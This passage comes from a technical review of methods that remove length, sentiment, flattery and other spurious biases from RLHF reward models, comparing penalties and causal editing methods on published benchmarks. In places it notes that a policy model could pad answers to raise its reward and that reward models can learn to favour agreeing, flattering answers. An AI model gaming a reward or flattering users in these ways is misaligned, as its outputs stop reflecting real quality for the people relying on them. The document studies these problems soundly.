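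The test for each classifier replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these swaps on both tasks. On the clothing task, the unconditional penalty made predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

Veitch and colleagues also changed the strength and direction of the link between sentiment and label in the test data. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the link moved away from its value in training, and on the helpfulness task it ended up worse than chance. With the matching penalty, accuracy fell much less, but it was somewhat lower on data like the training set. They attribute this lower accuracy to the loss of a spurious correlation, which explains at least part of it, since they planted the correlation. But their example of the enthusiastic reviewer suggests that some of the accuracy on helpfulness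 could have been lost because the penalty removed real signal, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

### When the penalty produces one constant answer

The last of the 2021 experiments used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In the training data, sentences with words like "not" are much more likely to be contradictions, because people asked to write a contradiction often just added a negation. The writers received the label before writing the sentence, so the conditional penalty applies here too.

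Veitch and colleagues grouped the test sentences by label and by whether they contained a negation word, and looked at the group with the lowest accuracy. The conditional penalty made that accuracy much higher and lowered overall accuracy only a little. The unconditional penalty did not help.

This is encouraging, because negation changes what a sentence means. When Joshi and colleagues erased word overlap, another meaningful feature, from a model's hidden states, accuracy on the same kind of task fell sharply. A conditional penalty on the output is less restrictive, because it lets the classifier use "not" to work out the meaning as long as its predictions for sentences with the same label do not vary with the presence of a negation word.

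At high weights, however, the classifier gave the same answer to every input, and accuracy in the worst group fell to zero. Constant answers escape the penalty, and the loss from giving them is limited. With three equally common labels, a classifier that always assigns each a probability of one third has a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. If a useful classifier has a loss of $L$ and its remaining dependence is $D$, the constant one has the lower total once

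$$\lambda > \frac{1.10-L}{D}$$

With $L=0.5$ and $D=0.05$, that happens at a weight of 12. The experiments used weights of up to 128. Even a classifier whose output is truly independent can show some dependence in a finite batch, so $D$ rarely reaches zero. The limit is lower for a reward model, because giving every answer the same score has a ranking loss of only 0.69.

Even if a penalty doesn't make the reward model give every text the same score, it can do harm by shrinking the differences between scores until noise in reinforcement learning outweighs them. This could have happened on the film reviews, but Wang and colleagues do not publish the scores needed to check.

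### Topic and other attributes that may matter

Topic, sentiment and flattery are not known to affect quality. In the closest test of topic, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried to make a reward model insensitive to whether a prompt was an ordinary request or an attempt to elicit harmful content. Each of their 30,000 training comparisons was labelled for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and they varied how often this labelling goal matched the type of prompt. They trained an adversary to predict the goal from the model's hidden state, using the goal as a proxy for prompt type.

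Adding the adversary raised accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain, from 58.6% to 61.3%, was on mismatched test cases after training on data in which goal and prompt type matched 80% of the time. The only loss was 0.3 points, on mismatched cases after training on data with no mismatches. As with DIR, though, accuracy rose slightly (by 0.3 and 0.8 points) even when goal and type were unrelated and the adversary had nothing to remove.

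This may seem surprising, because prompt type affects which answer is better. For example, refusing is a good reply to a dangerous request but not to a harmless one. Perhaps the adversary removed only part of the information, or the reward model compared the answer with the request before the point where the adversary acted. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether either explanation is right.

When the topic belongs to the prompt, both answers in a pair share it, so removing a fixed score gap between topics does no harm. But the model may also lose the ability to apply different standards to different topics. For example, a warning to see a doctor may improve an answer about chest pain but clutter one about soup. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that topic rarely just adds a fixed number of points to the score, so this risk is common.

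No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed topic from a reward model where topic was known to affect quality. Recent work concentrates on style. Shinoda and colleagues cover five style features, including length and the number of paragraphs, and Yang and colleagues treat flattery, like length, as irrelevant to the true reward. The one hint of unintended damage to a more substantial attribute comes from Reber and colleagues, who used their double-rewriting method on a reward model built to reduce several biases and suspect that the model had also come to penalise complexity.

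Removing the influence of age from a reward model may sometimes remove a legitimate consideration. Wang and colleagues tried to remove the influence of age, gender and race, then measured how far these attributes shifted the trained language model's yes-or-no decisions about people. When names only hinted at gender and race, the unconditional penalty reduced the effect of age from 0.261 to 0.036, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 0.060. One of the questions was whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant, where age is arguably medically relevant. The researchers checked for side effects by comparing answers to 1,000 general queries and found little change, but that comparison would not show whether the model had stopped using age where a doctor would use it.

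### Matching the penalty to the data

In most of these experiments, the better penalty was the one that fits the origin of the link between attribute and label.

| Experiment | Origin of the link | Penalty that fits | Penalty that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flattery | Researchers placed the phrase according to the label | Conditional | Conditional |
| Planted word endings | Researchers selected reviews by rating and ending | Conditional | Conditional |
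| Clothing tag | Researchers selected reviews by tag and sentiment | Conditional | Conditional |
| Helpful votes | Researchers set different thresholds by sentiment | Unconditional | Unconditional |
| Sentence inference | Writers used negation to produce contradictions | Conditional | Conditional |
| Concepts, Yelp and Amazon | Researchers filtered reviews by concept and sentiment | Either | Conditional |
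| Concepts, IMDB | Researchers filtered reviews by concept and sentiment | Either | Unconditional for accuracy, conditional for bias |

On the concept data, a correct score passes both the pooled and the conditional test, but the conditional penalty is better at detecting the shortcut. A reward model that relies on the concept becomes more confident when the shortcut agrees with the label, so it scores correct words higher and wrong words lower. The conditional penalty detects the change in each group's average. When the scores are pooled, the two shifts cancel in the average and only the spread widens. This could explain the results on Yelp and Amazon, but it makes the drop on IMDB look even more like a training failure.

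The match is also a reason for caution in applying the flattery result to real preference data. Wang and colleagues already knew which answer was correct when they decided where to put the phrase. Real annotators read an answer first, and some then choose it because it agrees with them. Flattery then distorts the label, and the theory favours the unconditional penalty, even though that penalty did much worse on the planted phrase. As in the earlier example of annotators who approved every long answer, a conditional penalty could make an unbiased reward model look biased. A developer who picked the conditional penalty because it reduced planted flattery to 19.8% could train the reward model to copy the annotators' preference for answers that agree with them.

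## Methods that keep the useful part of the attribute

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its useful content $c$ and its length $\ell$:

$$r=\beta c+\gamma \ell$$

Annotators who favour length for its own sake push $\gamma$ above zero. Correcting only this bias would set $\gamma$ to zero and leave $\beta$ unchanged. An independence penalty instead pushes $\gamma$ below zero, because if content rises by $a$ for each extra unit of length, the score is uncorrelated with length only when $\gamma=-\beta a$.

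Four kinds of method are meant to keep the quality signal that the penalty removes. The first adjusts the weight given to length according to the prompt, the second compares edited answers that differ in only one respect, the third estimates the effect of length and removes it, and the fourth recovers the content from the text.

### Letting the prompt set the weight

Bu and colleagues start from the design of *ODIN*, with a quality head and a length head on the same hidden state. They add a third head that reads only the prompt and outputs a weight $p(x)$. The final score is

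$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+p(x)\,l(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the quality score and $l$ the length score. The training loss has four parts:

1. A ranking loss makes the combined score predict the labels.
2. Two more ranking losses make each head predict the labels by itself.
3. *ODIN*'s correlation term ties the length score to token counts and separates the quality score from them.
4. *ODIN*'s right-angle term keeps the weights of the two heads apart.

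The causal assumption is that the prompt determines how much length matters. This suits a request for a tutorial or a one-line answer, but it fits less well when two answers to the same prompt are both long, one because it includes a worked example and the other because it repeats itself. Training ties the length score to token counts, so both answers receive a similar bonus. During reinforcement learning, a language model could increase its reward by padding its answers to any prompt where the weight on length is positive.

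The weight can also relearn annotator bias, because it is learned from the same preference labels as the rest of the model. Suppose the quality scores are tied on some type of prompt and annotators choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. The ranking loss is lowest when the length term scores the longer answer $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ higher. That number is the same whether the longer answers were better in 60% of pairs or the annotators mistook length for thoroughness. If annotators rely on length most when they don't know the subject, longer answers on difficult subjects will get the largest unjustified bonus.

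The adaptive method did poorly in an outside test. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, and used the adaptive method as one of its baselines on mathematics problems. For each problem, a reward model picked one of 16 solutions, eight of which were lengthened copies of the other eight. With solutions from three language models, the adaptive method picked longer solutions than an uncorrected reward model did and had lower average accuracy: 57.6% against 57.9%, 43.8% against 48.2%, and 40.9% against 44.8%. The test doesn't suit the method well, since mathematics problems give a prompt-based weight little to adapt to, but it shows that adding length back can do harm even when the method is designed to add only the useful part.

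Developers could train the length weight on different labels, such as careful human judgments of edited answers. The weight would still depend on the prompt, but the labels used to train it would no longer contain the bias.

### Training on edited pairs

If an editor lengthens an answer without changing its content, its score should stay the same. Training a reward model to give both versions equal scores drives $\gamma$ to zero but does not constrain $\beta$.

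Real editors are less precise and may add $\delta$ units of content with each unit of length. Equal scores then require $\gamma=-\beta\delta$, which is the formula for an independence penalty with $\delta$ in place of $a$. An editor that adds a tenth as much content per word as an ordinary writer would cause a tenth of the overcorrection. Even imperfect edits can therefore do much less damage than a penalty.

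Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, treat an answer as the product of its content and its length, and assume that an editor can change either one alone. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 50,000 preference pairs in which the chosen answer is clearly longer.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites keep the meaning and match the length of the other answer in the pair, mainly by adding or cutting filler and repetition. Others keep the length and change the meaning, for example by dropping details or swapping facts.
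3. Have a reference reward model judge each pair before and after the length edits. If its preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons, count the pair as length-biased.
4. Train on the reversed preferences from the biased pairs, and also train the reward model to prefer each original answer to the version with changed content.

In the third step, 47% of the pairs counted as biased. The final training set had about 412,000 pairs.

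The new labels depend on the reference model, which the procedure has just shown to be unreliable. Suppose answer A gives five correct steps in 300 words and answer B gives three in 100 words. The editor fits all five of A's steps into 100 words, and this version should beat B. But a reference model that preferred A only for its length may now pick B, and the procedure then labels B as the better answer. Even though the edit was perfect, this label trains the reward model to give no credit for two extra correct steps. The 47% figure is about what one would expect if the reference model's choice at equal length were unrelated to its original choice.

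The content edits have a similar problem. One of them, "elaboration", makes an answer more specific. In an example about a musician, the elaborated version names two hit songs that the original leaves out. Training then ranks this version below the original, on the assumption that its content is worse.

Kim and colleagues report that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance, but their RewardBench figures support only the claim about length bias.

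| Test pairs | Original reward model | After training on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Hard chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Human preferences where the shorter answer won | 24.9% | 49.3% |

The first four rows come from RewardBench, and their average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. But guessing would score 50%, and the retrained model is within three points of that in every row. The original model had a strong preference that helped on ordinary chat and hurt on safety. Training removed this preference, but the scores show little sign that the model learned to judge content instead.

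Other results are better. On the factuality questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 46.1%. Language models trained on the new scores also improved. Their win rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, or from 19.0% to 37.2% with length control, while their answers became 45% shorter. Much of this gain may come from cutting padding, which does not require a reward model that judges content well.

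### Editing the attributes that matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that the true reward depends only on the question and a short list of causal attributes, such as accuracy or relevance. They treat everything else about the answer as spurious, so they don't have to name the unwanted attributes.

The Crome method uses a large language model to identify which attributes matter for each question. The same model then rewrites the better answer to be worse on one of those attributes, and the worse answer to be better on one. The reward model is trained on pairs of original and rewritten answers so that it learns to respond to these attributes.

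A second set of pairs teaches it what to ignore. Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, such as two summaries of a seventeenth-century comedy under a question about computer cables. Neither answer helps, so the label is a tie. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest when the scores are equal. A reward model that gives every long answer a fixed bonus will do badly on these pairs.

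Even with the ties, a reward model could score all irrelevant answers equally and still favour length among relevant ones, which are the answers that matter in practice. The language model that writes the list of attributes may also introduce bias by giving thoroughness too much or too little weight. In one example the list includes conciseness, so brevity can raise an answer's score where the question seems to call for it. This is more flexible than treating length as a nuisance everywhere, but it leaves the decision to a language model instead of the designer.

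Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and from 81.2% to 87.8% for a model that compares two answers directly. The second model's accuracy also rose from 63.5% to 83.2% on pairs where the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter. On RewardBench 2, it improved by 7 points on factuality and 12 on safety, but fell by about 2 points each on mathematics and precise instruction-following.

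Language models trained on preferences labelled by Crome wrote answers 4% shorter than those trained with an ordinary reward model. Their length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, and their raw win rate from 77.7% to 78.5%. With *ODIN*, answers were about half as long and the raw win rate was 38.5%. Crome seems to have improved how content was scored while leaving most of the length in place, including any length that annotators had overrated.

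### Whether an editor can change only the length

Lengthening an answer is easier than shortening it, because any answer has room for filler, but one with no spare words can't be shortened without losing content. Srivastava and colleagues accept that their rewrites may change other attributes along with the intended one.

Among these studies, only Zheng and colleagues had people check the edits, and they checked only lengthening. People compared 300 expanded passages of mathematical reasoning with the originals and judged that 95.3% had kept their meaning. If the same failure rate applied to the 474,000 rewrites that Kim and colleagues made to change length alone, about 22,000 of them would have changed the content too. Their automatic filter removed only about 2,000. They had trained it on the rewrites, labelling every length edit as preserving the meaning and every content edit as changing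 it. The filter therefore learned to tell the two kinds of edit apart, which is a weak test of whether a particular edit worked.

An edit that keeps a response's meaning may also lower its quality. A beginner may need an explanation that goes slowly and repeats its main point. An editor would cut the repetition as filler, and a reward model trained on such edits would stop rewarding it.

### Fitting a length curve

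Methods of the third kind try to measure the bias directly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* objects that earlier methods assume a straight-line relation between length and reward. Its own method, FiMi-RM, trains an ordinary reward model first and lets it pick up the bias. A small neural network then receives the token count of each answer and nothing else, and learns to output a number $\hat r(\ell)$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. After that, the reward model trains on

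$$L+\big|\rho(r,\hat r(\ell))\big|$$

where $L$ is the usual ranking loss. The two networks take turns every eight steps, so if the reward model develops a new dependence on length, the small network can find it.

Nothing prevents the curve from absorbing quality. The function of length that correlates best with the reward is the average reward at each length, and that average includes the content that longer answers usually have. In the formula at the start of this section, the slope of the fitted line is $\beta a+\gamma$, where only $\gamma$ is bias. Subtracting the whole line leaves

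$$r-(\beta a+\gamma)\ell=\beta c-\beta a\ell$$

which is what an independence penalty gives. With $\beta=1$, $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.3$, the curve has a slope of 0.8, and more than half of it is quality. A more flexible curve doesn't help, since it only captures more of whatever length predicts.

The fitted curve rises steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattens or dips slightly. The paper interprets this as the shape of the bias, but real quality could easily follow the same curve, because very short answers often leave out something important and extra length eventually stops helping.

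FiMi-RM removed less than the formula suggests. The table gives its accuracy on dialogue comparisons in which annotators chose the longer answer 58% of the time. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies. As before, $d$ measures how well a model's choices track the annotators' once a fixed preference for length is set aside.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen | Longer answer scores higher | d |
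|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% | 1.04 |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% | 0.81 |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% | 0.92 |

The corrected models show no loss in $d$, and they still favour the longer answer slightly more than half the time. This is possible because the penalty pools answers to different prompts, as *ODIN* does. As with the adaptive method, the models favour the longer answer about as often as the annotators did, which is right only if the annotators had no length bias.

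Language models trained with FiMi-RM also did well. A model trained on preferences labelled by the Qwen reward model gave answers that were 31% shorter, yet its raw win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3% and its length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. Because both rates rose, the judge's bias toward longer answers can't explain the gain.

### Estimating the bias from scrambled text

*CoLD* estimates the bias with a network that sees the text as well as its length. The causal diagram has one path from a reasoning step to its score through correctness and another through length. Zheng and colleagues want to block the second path. They compute

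$$r^*=r\,\sigma(b)-k\,\sigma(b)-\alpha\ell$$

where $r$ is the original score between 0 and 1, $b$ is the output of the bias network, $k$ is a constant, and $\alpha\ell$ is an ordinary length penalty. During training, one term rewards the bias network for correlating with length, another penalises the reward model for doing so, and together the two networks must predict whether each step is correct.

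If the bias network read the original text, it could learn to recognise correct reasoning, and the method would then subtract quality. To prevent this, *CoLD* adds random noise to the numerical codes of the network's input tokens, which turns most of them into other tokens but keeps their count the same. Without the noise, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% on competition problems and from 73.8% to 71.4% on school problems. *CoLD* attributes the drop to "semantic leakage", meaning that the bias network had learned something about content.

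The noise can hide only the meaning of the words, so if longer steps are more often correct, the number of tokens still carries information about correctness, however badly the text is scrambled. The paper notes that extremely short steps often lack valid reasoning, so the two paths in its diagram are not fully separate.

The formula is also less of a subtraction than it looks. It can be rewritten as

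$$r^*=(r-k)\,\sigma(b)-\alpha\ell$$

Setting $k$ to 1.1 worked well overall. Since $r$ is below 1, the bracket is then negative, and a larger bias estimate lowers the score. When $\sigma(b)$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a step that scored 0.9 loses 0.06 points and a step that scored 0.2 loses 0.27. Long steps that look correct therefore lose little, which may help to protect useful reasoning. But for one language model the best value of $k$ was 0.7, which makes the step that scored 0.9 gain 0.06 points instead. The formula can therefore lower or raise the score of a step that appears long, depending on the value of $k$, which is chosen by trial.

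Zheng and colleagues also varied the strength of the ordinary length penalty. These results are some of the clearest evidence of overcorrection, because mathematics answers are either right or wrong. The table shows averages across competition and school problems, using solutions from two language models.

| Penalty per token | Accuracy, Llama 3 70B | Length | Accuracy, MetaMath 7B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
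| 0.00001 | 60.6% | 281 | 48.1% | 327 |
| 0.0001 | 61.5% | 258 | 49.3% | 308 |
| 0.001 | 60.6% | 222 | 47.9% | 248 |
| 0.01 | 56.8% | 202 | 40.7% | 212 |
| 0.1 | 53.7% | 200 | 35.3% | 209 |

An uncorrected reward model reached 57.9% and 48.2%. A moderate penalty therefore helped, but a penalty of 0.01 or more did worse than no correction. At 0.01, fifty extra tokens lower the score by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the selection depends mostly on brevity. Removing annotator bias can't explain the losses, because annotators' taste doesn't affect whether the final answer is correct.

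At its chosen settings, *CoLD* also improved the selection of solutions by newer language models, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But a version that left the original reward model unchanged lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point for one combination of reward model and language model.

### Freezing neurons that track length

Shinoda and colleagues correct a trained reward model as it runs. They feed it 500 examples and record the activity of each neuron after the last token. Then they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length or with one of four other features: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. When the reward model scores a new answer, they set each of those neurons to its median activity over the 500 examples.

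If $m$ stands for the selected neurons and $m^*$ for their fixed values, the comparison between two answers becomes

$$r(y_1,m^*)-r(y_2,m^*)$$

In causal terms, this is a controlled direct effect, the effect of the text on the score with one path held constant. It removes the bias and nothing else if the selected neurons carry only style and all of style's influence on the score passes through them.

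Correlation can't establish either condition. A neuron that responds to complete explanations will also correlate with length, and freezing it removes credit for completeness. Neurons just below the cut-off may still pass on information about length. Shinoda and colleagues chose the number of neurons by trying 100 settings on the sample, which provides a practical safeguard because a very damaging setting should show up there. The search led them to freeze about 21,000 neurons in one reward model, or 1.7% of the total, but only about 1,900 in the other, or less than 0.1%, which may explain why the second model kept its length preference.

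Language models trained with the edited scores had higher length-controlled win rates in all four combinations tested, with gains of 0.4 to 4.4 points. The raw win rate rose in three of the four. Average answer length changed by no more than about 2%, so shorter answers don't explain the gains. The gains may come from the other four style features, although some gains are small enough to be due to chance.

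### Recovering content as a hidden cause

The fourth approach tries to find $c$ itself. It treats the text as the product of hidden causes and trains the reward model only on the ones that determine quality.

Ordinary text is not enough to identify the hidden causes. Suppose content and wordiness are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, then have the same joint distribution as content and wordiness themselves. A network that learned the sum and difference would fit the data as well as one that learned content and wordiness. Any proof that a method separates the two therefore needs further assumptions or a different kind of data.

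Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) supply both in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. Their theory uses pairs of observations, such as an image and an altered copy of it. Content is whatever the two share, and style is whatever may change. They prove that a network can recover all of the content, up to a reversible change of coordinates, under these conditions:

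- The hidden causes determine the observation smoothly and reversibly, so no content is lost.
- The hidden causes vary smoothly, without large gaps in their possible combinations.
- Both versions have exactly the same content.
- Every style feature changes in some of the pairs, and can take any value near its original one.
- The network gives both versions the same representation, while otherwise spreading its representations as widely as possible over the right number of dimensions.

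The theorem allows style to depend on content. Even when a thorough answer needs more words, the method can fully recover its thoroughness, which an independence penalty cannot do.

If the theorem is applied to reward models, the result again depends on what the editor changes. The pairs would be answers rewritten at different lengths. If shortening an answer removes an example, the network will treat examples as style and ignore them. If the edits never change a confident tone, the network will treat that tone as content, and the reward model can still favour it. Text also meets the smoothness conditions only approximately, because words are discrete.

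*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) addresses reward models directly. It assumes that spurious and non-spurious hidden variables generate the text, and proves that, under its assumptions, the non-spurious ones can be recovered even without measuring a proxy for the spurious ones. Length that leads a writer to include more useful content doesn't fit naturally into this two-way division, or into the factored model of Yang and colleagues.

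Even perfect separation would not remove all annotator bias. In the earlier example, quality was coverage plus correctness, length was coverage plus padding, and annotators rated answers by $Q+bL$. A reward model that sees only coverage and correctness can't respond to padding. But the labels still favour length, and coverage takes up space, so the model learns

$$(1+b)\,C+E$$

It gives coverage too much credit. The result is still better than either alternative from the earlier table:

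| Bias b | Uncorrected | Independent of length | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 83% | 96% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| 2 | 77% | 83% | 85% |

Each figure is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly. A designer who had separated the features could do even better by including length during training and dropping its term afterwards. The length term would then account for the annotators' bias, coverage would get its proper weight, and the remaining score would be $C+E$, which is quality. *ODIN* also discards a length head after training, but its correlation penalty removes part of the credit for coverage.

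### Choosing what to remove

| Method | Causal assumption | How it can overcorrect | What bias it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weight (Bu and colleagues) | The prompt determines how much length matters | Useful detail gets too little credit on prompts with a low weight | The weight copies annotator bias |
| Relabelled edits (Kim and colleagues) | An editor can change length or content alone | A weak judge labels fuller content as worse | The judge's other preferences |
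| Rubric edits (Srivastava and colleagues) | Quality depends only on the listed attributes | The list leaves out something useful | A preference for length among relevant answers |
| Length curve (FiMi-RM) | Whatever length predicts is bias | The curve includes quality | Preferences within a prompt |
| Scrambled text (Zheng and colleagues) | Length and correctness affect the score by separate paths | Length itself predicts correctness, or the penalty is too strong | Bias that the estimate misses |
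| Frozen neurons (Shinoda and colleagues) | The selected neurons carry only style | The neurons also carry content | Other neurons pass on length |
| Hidden causes | Content and style are separable | Edits that remove content make it look like style | The labels overrate content that takes up space |

None of these methods can identify from preference labels alone which part of the link between length and quality is deserved. That information has to come from another source, such as an editor, a list of attributes or an assumption about the prompt. A designer can supply it by naming the causal path to block. For example, the designer can specify that a longer answer may score higher for containing a worked example, but not for repeating one. This rule suggests a test in which careful judges compare answers with and without the example, and with and without the repetition. It also identifies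 which edits to train on. Of the methods in the table, training on edited pairs applies such a rule most directly, provided the labels come from someone who can judge the content.

When nobody can name the path, an independence penalty may be a reasonable choice, but the designer should first estimate how much quality signal it would remove. Careful judges could grade a few hundred answers on a scale that doesn't reward length for its own sake. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.3, the best score that is independent of length can still explain 91% of the variance in quality, at least for roughly normal data. At a correlation of 0.6, it can explain only 64%. The designer could also use the grades to find the prompts where the penalty would remove the most signal, and exempt them.
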